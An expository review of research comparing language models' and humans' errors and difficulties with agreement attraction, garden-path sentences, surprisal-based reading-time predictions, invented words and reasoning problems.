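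Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, elicited the mistake in three experiments. Speakers heard the beginning of a sentence, repeated it and finished the sentence as they liked. They made many more agreement errors when the beginning contained an attractor. Bock and Cutting (1992) found that people made somewhat more errors when the attractor was in a prepositional phrase ("the demo tape from the popular rock singers") than when it was in a relative clause ("the demo tape that promoted the rock singers"). Word order can't easily explain this, since the attractor comes last in both. Psychologists took this as evidence that people build a hierarchy of phrases as they process a sentence, and that the boundary of a relative clause reduces interference from the nouns inside it.

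### Similar error rates, different patterns

The first detailed comparisons with AI used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. Transformers, the design behind today's chat assistants, have since replaced them in most uses. In 2016 Linzen and two colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. The networks were wrong less than 1% of the time and, like people, made more mistakes when there was an attractor.

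In *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, Linzen and Leonard (2018) examined whether the resemblance went further. They trained 40 networks on about 1.27 million sentence beginnings and tested them on material from the 1992 experiment. They also had 384 people read the same test beginnings and choose between "is" and "are".

Attractors raised the error rates of both people and networks, and a plural attractor after a singular subject raised them more than a singular attractor after a plural subject. When the plural attractor was in a relative clause, the error rates were almost equal, at about 23% for people and 24% for the larger networks. When it was in a prepositional phrase, the networks made far fewer errors and people made slightly more. Only one of the three versions of the experiment clearly showed the difference in people by itself, so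 the evidence that relative clauses helped people is much weaker than the evidence that they made the networks worse.

A second experiment used sentence beginnings with two possible attractors, such as "the bird that ate the worms near the trees". For people, only the first attractor mattered, and "worms" caused as many errors with "tree" as with "trees". For the networks, the effects added up, so two plural attractors caused more errors than one. The number of plural attractors should not affect a system that finds the subject from the structure of the sentence, so this result suggests that the networks were combining evidence from several nouns.

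In these sentences, "worms" affected both people and the networks more than "trees" did, but apparently for different reasons. "Worms" was both closer to the subject and directly inside the relative clause, so the original sentences could not show which of the two mattered. When Linzen and Leonard reversed the order, as in "the bird near the trees that eats the worms", the networks' error rate more than doubled, and "trees" still had no effect on them, although it was now closer to the subject. They did not test people on the reversed sentences, but an earlier experiment with two prepositional phrases had found that the noun closer to the subject distracts people more.

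Linzen and Leonard suspected that the networks had learned to treat relative clauses as short. They tested this with "the lion that the tigers ate", where the verb inside the clause should agree with "tigers" and the main verb, which comes after "ate", should agree with "lion". When they lengthened the clause to "the lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate", the networks made fewer errors on the main verb but more on the verb inside the clause, choosing a singular to match "lion" although "tigers" came immediately before. These extra errors make sense if the networks treated the clause as over after a few words, but not if they used its verb to recognise where it ended. Treating clauses as short is a shortcut because it gives the right verb in most sentences but fails when a clause is unusually long.

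The networks probably did not learn to make attraction errors by copying writers' mistakes, because Linzen and Leonard removed sentences with subject-verb disagreement from the training text.

### Later tests on transformers

Linzen and Leonard's networks learned only to predict the number of a verb, while people have to learn a whole language. In *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, Arehalli and Linzen (2024) therefore used recurrent networks trained to predict the next word, along with GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. To simulate a person's choice, they rescaled the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" to add up to 1. If a model gives "is" 6% and "are" 2%, it counts as choosing "are" a quarter of the time. The table shows eight effects from experiments with people and whether the models reproduced them.

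| Effect in people | Recurrent networks | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| More attraction from a prepositional phrase than from a relative clause | no | no |
| More attraction from plural nouns than from singular ones | yes | yes |
| In "the threat to the presidents of the companies", more attraction from "presidents" than from "companies" | reversed | yes |
| More plural verbs after "the boy or the girls" than after "the boys or the girl" | yes | yes |
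| More plural verbs after "the gang on the motorcycles" (separate riders) than after "the gang near the motorcycles" (one group) | no | no |
| Less attraction from a direct object than from a noun after a preposition | no | yes |
| Attraction from a noun outside the relative clause that contains the verb | yes | no |
| Attractors make wrong verbs seem right, but don't make right verbs seem wrong | yes | no |

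The recurrent networks and GPT-2 each reproduced four of these effects, but only two of the effects were the same for both. On the sentences from the 1992 experiment, GPT-2 was wrong between 1% and 8% of the time, while the recurrent networks were often wrong more than half the time when there was an attractor. As with image models, more accurate models did not reliably have more humanlike error patterns.

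The results also weaken one conclusion from 2018. Recurrent networks trained on about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* again made more errors with relative clauses, but those trained on 80 million words from Wikipedia made about as many errors with relative clauses as with the other kind of phrase. The extra errors therefore came from how the networks had learned, not simply from their recurrent design.

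*Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (Lasri, Seminck and colleagues, 2022) compared 270 people with BERT, an early transformer that fills in a missing word using the words on both sides of it. The test covered nine sentence structures, with both ordinary sentences and sentences made of random words. Meaning should not affect agreement, but both BERT and people did worse on the meaningless sentences, especially when there was an attractor. People's accuracy on the nine structures accounted for 61% of the variation in BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentences and 65% on meaningless ones. Attractors in meaningless sentences hurt BERT more than they hurt people, while people had more trouble with complicated structures that had no attractor. Lasri and colleagues suggest that BERT relied more on nearby words. *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical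 agreement in humans* (Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer, 2023) found something similar in two other models, which, unlike people, were close to chance when the attractor was near the verb.

*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) is the widest test of transformers so far, comparing eleven models with people's reading times. Von der Malsburg and Padó measured each model's surprisal at the verb (the negative logarithm of the verb's probability), assuming that people read more predictable words faster. People read a verb that disagrees with its subject faster if an attractor (another noun in the sentence) matches the verb in number, but only when the subject is singular.

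All eleven models showed this effect with prepositional phrases, as in "the slogan on the posters were". The attractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by an average of 2.4 bits, making that verb about five times as probable. Nine models also showed a much weaker effect with plural subjects, which reading experiments have not found.

With relative clauses, as in "the marines who the officer want to promote", none of the models reproduced the human pattern, and their results often differed. For instance, ten of the eleven gave the correct verb "want" a higher probability after "the marine who the officers" than after "the marines who the officers". Theories of attraction predict that the singular "marine" would make "want" harder to process, if it had any effect.

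Von der Malsburg and Padó consider several explanations for these results. The verbs in the relative clauses were harder to predict, but if this were the cause, the larger models should have matched people better, and they did not. Transformers can also look back at every earlier word, while people have to retrieve the subject from a limited memory. Or the models may have learned attraction from mistakes in their training text, in which case they would match people on prepositional phrases by imitating human errors, not because the errors have the same cause. Linzen and Leonard found that a network can develop attraction even when such mistakes are filtered out of its training text, but these transformers may still have learned it from them. All eleven models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently.

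### Disputes over nested clauses and grammaticality judgements

"The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are rusty" has one agreement (man, holds) nested inside another (keys, are). In *Mechanisms for handling nested dependencies in neural-network language models and humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2021) found that a recurrent network did worst on the inner agreement. They then tested people, who also made more errors on the inner agreement.

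A year later Lakretz and other colleagues reported that transformers failed in a way that people did not. The transformers almost always got the inner verb right in sentences like "the keys that the man holds are rusty". Adding three words between the inner subject and its verb, such as "near the cabinet", brought their accuracy below chance. Random guessing would score at chance, so something in the sentence was systematically leading the models to the wrong verb. Lakretz and his colleagues concluded that transformers' grasp of grammar is brittle compared with people's.

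In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024), Andrew Lampinen replied that the comparison was unequal because people had received instructions and a lot of practice, while the models had to continue the sentences without either. When he put a short prompt before each test sentence, with much less material than people had practised on, large models made fewer errors than people, even on sentences with deeper nesting. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) cites a similar finding by Daniel Hardt, that models handled nested clauses almost perfectly after seeing examples.

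Lampinen's results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't process such sentences. They are weaker evidence that models process the sentences as people do, because a model that makes fewer errors than people still has a different error profile. The models also still make errors by default, when they are given no prompt, but it is unclear how people would behave in an equivalent situation.

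The other dispute is about whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatically correct. The models were much less accurate than people, changed their answers when asked again, and tended to say yes. Jennifer Hu and colleagues replied in 2024 by comparing the probability a model gives to a grammatical sentence with the probability it gives to a similar ungrammatical one. By this measure the models were highly accurate, and their probabilities followed finer differences in people's judgements. For example, both people and models tended to reject sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, although these are grammatical. Dentella and her colleagues objected that this comparison held people and models to different standards, because only the people had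 to answer a question.

Both results can be right. A model that says yes too often when asked whether sentences are grammatical may still distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical ones internally. Probabilities are therefore better evidence of what a model has learned than its answers are. Its answers are better evidence of what it does when asked, and only they can be compared directly with people's answers to see whether both make the same mistakes.

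### Understanding difficult sentences

Amouyal and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people and 31 models the same comprehension questions. They used seven sentence structures that people find difficult. Four were garden-path structures, in which the opening words lead readers to an interpretation that later words rule out. People saw each sentence one word at a time and then had five seconds to answer. Each person answered only one test question, so nobody could improve with practice. The researchers first gave the models example questions that did not use the difficult structures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with GPT-5 set to low reasoning effort.

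| Sentence | Question | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. (garden path) | Did the man hunt the deer? | 13.3 | 32 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. (garden path) | Are there complex houses? | 18.5 | 45 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? | 28.0 | 83 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. (garden path) | Did the policeman see the lights? | 29.7 | 45 |
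| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | 32.3 | 98 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? | 36.9 | 100 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. (garden path) | Did the chef hire someone? | 41.7 | 65 |

GPT-5 was much closer to people on the garden-path sentences than on the others. Across all the models, the average difference from human accuracy was 17 percentage points for garden-path sentences and between 33 and 37 for the other structures. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other structures mainly burden memory, and language models have more memory than people, while garden-path sentences require the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. They did not test this explanation. High reasoning effort removed most of GPT-5's difficulty, raising its accuracy on the four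 garden-path structures by 29 to 55 points.

Some of the human errors may come from reasonable guesses about the situation rather than from the sentence's structure. When the researchers reordered the first sentence to "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no misleading opening, people still gave the expected answer only 19% of the time. Many probably inferred that the man was hunting the deer. A model could give the same answer for the same reason, without misreading the grammar.

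Larger models generally had difficulty orderings closer to people's. The best match was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a rank correlation of 0.93. With seven structures, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours in the human ordering would give the same correlation. But the best of 31 random orderings would match that well about one time in ten, so the trend with size is better evidence than the top score.

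Amouyal and colleagues also compared each difficult sentence with an easier version. People did better on the easier version, as did most models of moderate ability. The weakest models did badly on both versions, and the strongest did well on both. A humanlike pattern of difficulty can therefore be a stage that models pass through as they improve.

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tried to make capable models fail by inserting sums between the words of sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". The models had to solve the sums before answering a question about the sentence. People under strain tend to replace an absurd meaning with a plausible one, and GPT-4o made more of these errors when it had to solve the sums. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models showed a similar but much smaller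 effect. However, four other models did about as badly when the prompt told them to ignore the sums, so the mere presence of the sums, rather than a memory limit, could explain those models' errors.

### Invented words

Tests with invented words make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering its training text. In the wug test, which psychologists first used with children, a person sees one "wug" and has to name two of them. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave a version of this test to 160 people and six models in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish (*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*). BERT failed almost completely, but the other models were about as accurate as people overall.

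The models' wrong answers often resembled people's. Both turned "sungus" into "sungi", presumably by analogy with "fungus" and "fungi", where the answer key required "sunguses". People also made typing errors and sometimes substituted a real word, such as "computer" for "fomputer". But people did worst in English, at 85%, while the models did worst in Catalan and outscored people in English. Pantelidou and colleagues found that the number of speakers of a language, their stand-in for the amount of training text, predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. Four languages are too few to separate these influences reliably, and the English words happened to resemble irregular nouns. The shared errors suggest that people and models both rely on analogy with familiar words, but the difference in which languages were hardest suggests that the models' success depends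 more on the amount of training text in each language.

*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger difference. People have intuitions about what invented words mean, partly because some letter patterns recur in words with related meanings, such as the "gl" in "glitter" and "glow". In the first experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word and chose which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. They typically split about 70 to 30, so a system that always chose the more popular answer would match an individual only about 70% of the time. The fastText program, which represents a word by all its overlapping strings of letters, matched individuals 66% of the time. Five language models matched them between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

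The models did better in a second experiment, which reversed the task and offered two real words as options. Four of the five matched people more often than chance, up to 60% of the time, compared with 58% for fastText. But similarity in letter patterns, as measured by fastText, helped predict agreement with people for only one model. With 50 items in each experiment, a weak influence on the others could have gone unnoticed.

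Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how language models receive text. The input is a sequence of chunks called tokens rather than individual letters, and a separate program chooses these chunks mainly by frequency. GPT-4o receives the invented word "mesetta" as "mes" and "etta", and the second chunk is a real Italian suffix meaning "small". It receives "silargloipe" as "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which has a recognisable meaning in Italian. The models may also have been trained on too little Italian. Minerva, the only one trained mainly on Italian, was also the only one to beat chance in the first experiment, although its lead was no longer statistically significant on the items that all five models had answered.

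## Are the words that surprise a language model the ones that slow human readers?

People often get through a sentence without making any mistake an experimenter could count, but they still spend longer on some words than on others. Experimenters can therefore use reading times to compare difficulty even without errors. They often collect these times through self-paced reading, in which dashes hide the sentence and each key press reveals the next word and hides the previous one. The time between presses is the reading time for a word.

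A language model has no comparable reading time, because a standard transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for every word. (Models that write out their reasoning do take longer over some problems, but that is a different comparison.) Researchers instead use surprisal, the measure that von der Malsburg and Padó applied to verbs. For a word with probability p, its value in bits is:

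surprisal = log₂(1/p)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/100 has about 6.6 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit.

According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, a word's difficulty rises in proportion to its surprisal. In this account, a reader divides their confidence among many possible structures for the sentence, and each new word rules some of them out. If the remaining structures had only 1% of the reader's confidence beforehand, the word's surprisal is 6.6 bits and the reader has to update a lot. In the strongest version of the theory, the word that rules out the tempting interpretation of a garden-path sentence is also hard only because it is unexpected.

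### From bits to milliseconds

Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) tested this on 2,000 people in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. Each person read 52 test sentences mixed with 40 ordinary ones. They used the ordinary sentences to estimate how much each bit of surprisal slows readers, after allowing for the length, frequency and position of the words. Each bit of GPT-2 surprisal added about 1.1 milliseconds (ms) on the word itself and another 1.1 ms on the next word, since part of a slowdown often appears one word late. Readers should therefore spend about 6 ms longer on a word with 6.6 bits than on a word with 1 bit, and about 6 ms longer on the word after it.

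If surprisal theory is right, the same rate should apply to garden-path sentences. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", most readers assume that the girl fed a lamb, until "remained" shows that someone fed the lamb to the girl. "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm" has the same meaning without the ambiguity. The garden-path effect is the extra time people spend on the same words in the ambiguous version.

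*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives a simplified calculation for sentences of this type. GPT-2's surprisal for "remained" and the two words after it is about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous version. At roughly 2 ms per bit, readers should take about 8 ms longer, but they took over 300 ms longer.

Huang and colleagues tested three types of garden-path sentence. The table shows the average slowdown on the word after "remained" (or its equivalent in other sentences), where the effect was largest.

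| Ambiguous sentence | Change that removes the ambiguity | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm. | "who was" before "fed" | 202 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm. | comma after "attacked" | 150 ms |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm. | "that" after "found" | 64 ms |

Surprisal correctly predicted that people would slow down at this point, but not by how much. For the first type, GPT-2's surprisal predicted a slowdown of about 7 ms. Surprisal also could not rank the three types, because its predictions for them were too similar to tell apart. Even within a type, some sentences were reliably much harder than others, with slowdowns for the second type ranging from 59 to 258 ms. Surprisal accounted for about half of this variation at best.

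Readers also slowed down by 57 ms after an agreement error, as in "the doctors stops", about seven times the predicted slowdown. They slowed down more for the first two garden-path types, even though those sentences are grammatical. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may attribute the wrong verb to a typo or their own faulty memory and keep reading.

### Reading on and going back

In self-paced reading, people can't look back, so any extra effort shows up as a longer wait before the next key press. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, therefore showed the same sentences whole and tracked the eye movements of 368 readers. They compared these movements with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from transformers, recurrent networks and other designs, including some with humanlike memory limits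 or explicit grammatical structure.

They split the trials by whether the reader's eyes, after first reaching a word, moved on or went back to an earlier word. For each measure, they again used ordinary sentences to estimate the effect of one bit of surprisal. The table gives averages for the three garden-path types. The "critical" word is the one that rules out the first interpretation.

| Effect of the ambiguity | Word | People | Closest prediction |
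|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word before moving on | critical | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| | next | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often the eyes go back | critical | 92% | 8% |
| | next | 102% | 21% |
| Extra time on the word before going back | critical | 51 ms | 6 ms |
| Extra time to get past the word, including rereading | critical | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| | next | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted most of the slowdown when readers moved on. The exception was the word after the critical word in sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained", where readers slowed by 33 ms and the prediction was 11 ms. When readers went back, the predictions were between 5 and 20 times too small. The pattern was similar for object relative clauses, such as "the bus driver who the kids followed". At "the", readers slowed by 17 ms before moving on, close to the predicted 14 ms, but they went back 109%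 more often, and the highest prediction was a 36% increase.

Higher surprisal values could not plausibly close this gap. Timkey and colleagues calculate that producing even a low estimate of the last effect in the table would require a surprisal difference of about 34 bits between the two versions of a sentence, meaning the word would have to be about 17 billion times less probable in the ambiguous version. In the model they used, the highest surprisal of any word in the test sentences was 25 bits.

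They also checked whether the problem was the assumption that each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. If difficulty depended only on surprisal, two words with equal surprisal should be about equally hard, even if the relationship weren't linear. For words with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, readers who went back took an average of 802 ms to get past the following word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences. Differences in word length and frequency did not explain the gap.

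It is less certain that the predictions succeed for forward reading than that they fail for rereading. The 17 ms effect has a margin of about 10 ms either way, so a prediction of 8 ms or 25 ms would also have fit. The trials in which the eyes moved on probably include many in which the reader never adopted the wrong interpretation or never noticed the problem. But neither concern could explain prediction errors as large as those for rereading.

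### A separate repair step

Timkey and colleagues think the part of the slowdown that word probability doesn't predict comes from repair. When a word doesn't fit the structure readers have built, they have to find the mistake and build another structure, and the word's probability doesn't reflect that work.

In *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*, Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026) built a statistical model of readers that includes such a step. A reader in the model may be inattentive, may adopt the wrong interpretation, and may repair it by rereading or by stopping to think. The model estimates the probability of each possibility and how long the different steps take. They fitted it to data from six experiments that used four methods of measuring reading.

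Adopting the wrong interpretation added only 11 to 18 ms by itself, while repairing it without rereading added 441 to 494 ms. An average slowdown can therefore be misleading. If readers spent 450 ms on a repair in four trials out of ten and lost no time in the others, the average would be 180 ms, which is far from the slowdown in any single trial.

The repair model improved predictions on data held back from fitting by 9,113 points over a baseline that used only text length, compared with 2,191 for a model based on GPT-2's surprisal. The points measure how much probability a model gave to what readers actually did. Adding surprisal to the repair model raised its score to 9,453, so predictability still seems to matter. However, the surprisal model had to treat all trials as the same kind of event, so some of the repair model's advantage could come from allowing for different kinds of trial,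 such as inattentive ones, rather than from repair. The advantage was greatest when people read slowly or went back, as expected if repair were the reason.

### Do models keep more interpretations open?

Surprisal theory could still be right if language models predict words differently than people do. A model might keep track of several interpretations of a sentence where a person keeps track of one or two, and the critical word would then have lower surprisal for the model than for the person.

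Suppose a reader gives "the girl fed a lamb" a 95% chance and "someone fed the girl lamb" a 5% chance. The next word, "remained", has a probability of 1 in 10,000 on the first interpretation and 1 in 50 on the second. With both interpretations open, its probability is:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0011

This is a surprisal of 9.8 bits. A reader who has dropped the second, correct interpretation gives "remained" a probability of 0.0001, which is a surprisal of 13.3 bits. At 2 ms per bit, the extra 3.5 bits add only 7 ms to the reading time.

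Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested the idea with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's grammatical structure along with its words. They limited the number of possible structures a model could track at once, from 1,000 down to 1. Garden-path effects were largest when the limit was between two and ten. They were smallest when it was one, because the single structure was usually a poor one even for the unambiguous sentence, so the critical word was surprising in both the ambiguous and unambiguous versions.

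But every predicted effect was far smaller than the human one, even when the researchers removed all the structures that fitted the correct interpretation. This was mainly because the models gave the critical word too high a probability under the wrong interpretation, where it is ungrammatical. Models that kept more structures open also fitted reading times on ordinary sentences better. If people had a fixed limit on the number of interpretations, the same setting should have worked best for both kinds of sentence.

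### A model trained to fit the slowdown

In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026), Yoshida, Isono and colleagues tried to build a model whose surprisal does match the slowdown. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected, adjusting its probabilities so that predicted times came closer to the real ones. They then tested it on other garden-path sentences, with different ambiguous verbs and different words at the critical point.

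Before this training, the smallest version of GPT-2 accounted for 7% to 19% of the human slowdown on the word after the critical word, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards, it accounted for 73% to 83% and ranked the three types in the same order as human readers did. Training on one type improved predictions for the others. The trained model also fitted reading times on three collections of ordinary text better than the original did.

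The method worked less well on some sentences. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", and the usual explanation is that they have to retrieve "the reporter" from memory. After training on such sentences, the best model accounted for only 22% of that slowdown. Yoshida and colleagues take this as a sign that their method can't make surprisal fit every kind of reading difficulty, though they say more training data might change the result.

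Their existence proof shows that surprisal from a working language model can account for most of the garden-path effect in self-paced reading, so the failure of hundreds of existing models can't prove that surprisal theory is wrong. But this model learned its expectations from the slowdowns it was meant to explain, so the result doesn't show that people have the same expectations. The model also became worse at predicting text. On one collection of stories, its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words it was choosing among) rose from 53 to 80.

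Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that for any pattern of reading difficulty, there is a language model that fits it. For example, at a rate of 100 ms per bit, a word that takes 300 ms longer to read than another in the same context would get an eighth of the other's probability. If we set the probability of every possible next word this way and scale the probabilities to add up to 1, differences in surprisal will match differences in reading time exactly.

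Yoshida and colleagues did something harder than this, because they tested their model on new sentences and used ordinary ones to estimate how much each bit of surprisal slows readers. A satisfying explanation still needs independent evidence that people have these expectations. That evidence is hard to get by asking people to complete sentences, because measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of answers. Cotterell proposes deriving the probabilities from a separately justified account of the reader, such as one based on memory limits.

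Eye movements are also a problem for the idea that only the models' probabilities are wrong. When readers move on without rereading, they slow down by 17 ms, and existing models come close, predicting 12 ms. Making the extra surprisal in a garden-path sentence ten times as large would improve the predictions for rereading, but it would raise the predicted slowdown before moving on to about 120 ms. Self-paced reading can't reveal this conflict because it doesn't separate trials with rereading from trials without it. A repair step that readers use only some of the time is therefore the more likely explanation.

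### Better predictors can fit reading times worse

In studies up to about 2020, the better a model predicted the next word, the better its surprisal values usually fitted reading times. But Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that among 13 newer models from two families, the larger ones predicted text better but reading times worse. They underestimated the time people spend on names and overestimated the time spent on function words, such as conjunctions. Oh and Schuler suspect that the larger models had memorised sequences from their training text, so they could predict names that readers did not expect.

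The amount of training seems to be the main cause. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh (2023) compared models at different stages of training and found that most fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens. The Pythia models, which researchers often use for such studies, were trained on 300 billion. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of reading in Chinese, found that the fit also declines in models whose training text excluded the test passages. Prior exposure to those passages therefore does not seem to explain the decline.

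In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. They start by noting that readers usually spend less than 250 ms on a word and that the eyes need over 100 ms to prepare their next movement. Readers therefore decide to leave a word at most about 450 ms after first seeing the previous word. At that point the brain is still activating the previous word's meaning and has not had time to work it fully into the sentence.

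To test this, they calculated surprisal from counts of words and word sequences in collections of up to trillions of tokens, then compared it with eye-tracking data. Surprisal based on single words and word pairs fitted reading times best, and longer sequences fitted progressively worse. They then tracked three families of language models through training. Early on, a model's surprisal became more similar to the surprisal from word-pair counts, and its fit to reading times improved. With further training, both the similarity and the fit declined. The correlation between the two was at least 0.97 when reading time was measured as the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it.

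That correlation is strong, but anything else that peaks at the same stage of training would correlate just as well. At their best, the language models also fitted reading times slightly better than the raw counts did, so word pairs may not be the whole explanation. Michaelov and Levy claim only that the eyes often move on before deeper processing can affect them, not that people understand sentences through word pairs.

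If they are right, a worse fit to reading times doesn't mean that larger models generally process language less like people do. Michaelov and Levy cite evidence that more powerful models better predict other measures, including the N400, a brain response linked to activating a word's meaning. The decline may also depend on which layer of the model researchers use to measure surprisal. Cotterell cites a 2025 study by Kuribayashi and colleagues in which surprisal from the middle layers of larger models still matched human reading times well, but surprisal from the final layer, which produces the model's predictions, did not.

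## Do language models fail on the same reasoning and memory problems as people?

People understood most of the sentences in the reading experiments, so difficulty only slowed their reading. On harder problems, people also give wrong answers, and researchers can check whether models fail on the same ones.

### Explaining what happened in between

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested how people and models choose the best explanation when the facts don't settle the matter. Each item gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible events in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The two options are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the answer key lists the phone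 as correct.

Each of the 120 participants answered 40 of the 160 items, and on average they got 78.8% right. Arthur gave the same items to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers). People scored 82.5% on the items R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. These figures imply that R1 failed on about 17 items. The other seven models in the study showed a similar pattern. People scored 48.7% on items that at least three quarters of the models got wrong and 84.6% on items that at least three quarters got right.

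The items come from a public collection, so the models may have been trained on them. Arthur argues that the shared failures count against this, because a model that had memorised the answers would have got nearly all of them right. That is a good argument against complete memorisation, but it doesn't rule out partial memorisation. R1 was right about 89% of the time, and a model that had memorised many answers and worked out the rest would also fail mainly on hard items. Arthur acknowledges that earlier exposure could have inflated the models' accuracy.

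The items themselves could also explain the match. People as a group did no better than guessing on the items R1 missed, since guessing between two options gives 50%. Some of those items may have no clearly better explanation, or the answer key may be wrong, as it was for some of the ImageNet photographs. BERT was used to select pairs of explanations that were hard to tell apart, and such a filter can keep debatable items along with difficult ones. Two systems with quite different strategies would both do badly on a debatable item.

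### Problems that take longer

Reasoning models write much more before answering some questions than others, so researchers can compare the length of the reasoning with the time people take. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) did this for DeepSeek-R1 in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. The study covered seven kinds of reasoning problem, as summarised by Hu and Wang (2026) in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. The correlation between reasoning length and human response time averaged 0.57 across problems of the same kind, and was 0.97 when each kind's average length was compared with its average response time.

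The higher correlation is less informative because it is based on seven data points, and any system that solves problems step by step will tend to write more on the kinds of problems that need more steps. The correlations within each kind are harder for a system to produce unless it is somewhat sensitive to what makes one problem harder than another.

Arthur repeated the comparison on the story items, which have no formal structure that could reveal how hard they are. People took longer over longer items, so Arthur first removed the effect of length. The remaining correlation with people's times was 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, 0.33 for R1, and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model that had to be told to think step by step. The difference between R1 and V3 could be due to chance, so the match may not come from training for reasoning. Even GPT-OSS-120B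 accounted for only 35% of the variation in people's times that was not noise.

Several researchers objected to the original study. According to Hu and Wang, Ivan Vankov and colleagues changed GPT-OSS-120B's "reasoning effort" setting and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found that models write at length about problems as trivial as 2 + 2, and suggested that this wordiness is a learned habit. In a separate critique, Hu argued that the written reasoning may not represent the computation that produces the answer.

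Hu and Wang then tested two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings. The correlations with people's times hardly changed, but neither did the length of the reasoning on arithmetic problems, so this is a weak test. Their comparison of easier and harder sums is more useful. Adding a third number, using two-digit numbers or requiring a carry made people slower, and in 47 of 48 such comparisons the models also wrote more for the harder version. A model that was equally wordy on every problem would not show this pattern. However, we would expect longer reasoning on harder sums from almost any procedure that works through the digits, including ones that people don't use.

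Hu and other colleagues had also found that the match depends on how a model was trained. Smaller models trained to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones still wrote long explanations, but their average correlation with people's times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. A model can therefore write text that looks like careful reasoning without closely matching people's times.

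### One changed word

Arthur's study left open whether people and models share particular mistakes or only struggle with the same unclear items. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found more systematic mistakes. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with a missing word and two options to fill it. If soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, both people and models correctly say that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but both still often choose "warmer".

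People got 71% of the problems right. The model that matched them best, Gemma-4-12B, got 61%. The researchers sorted the problems into 22 groups, by the knowledge they required and by whether the missing word was part of the cause or the outcome. Across these groups, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the model preferred the right word. When a second set of participants later saw the questions they had missed again, they tended to repeat their mistakes, so inattention can't fully explain the errors.

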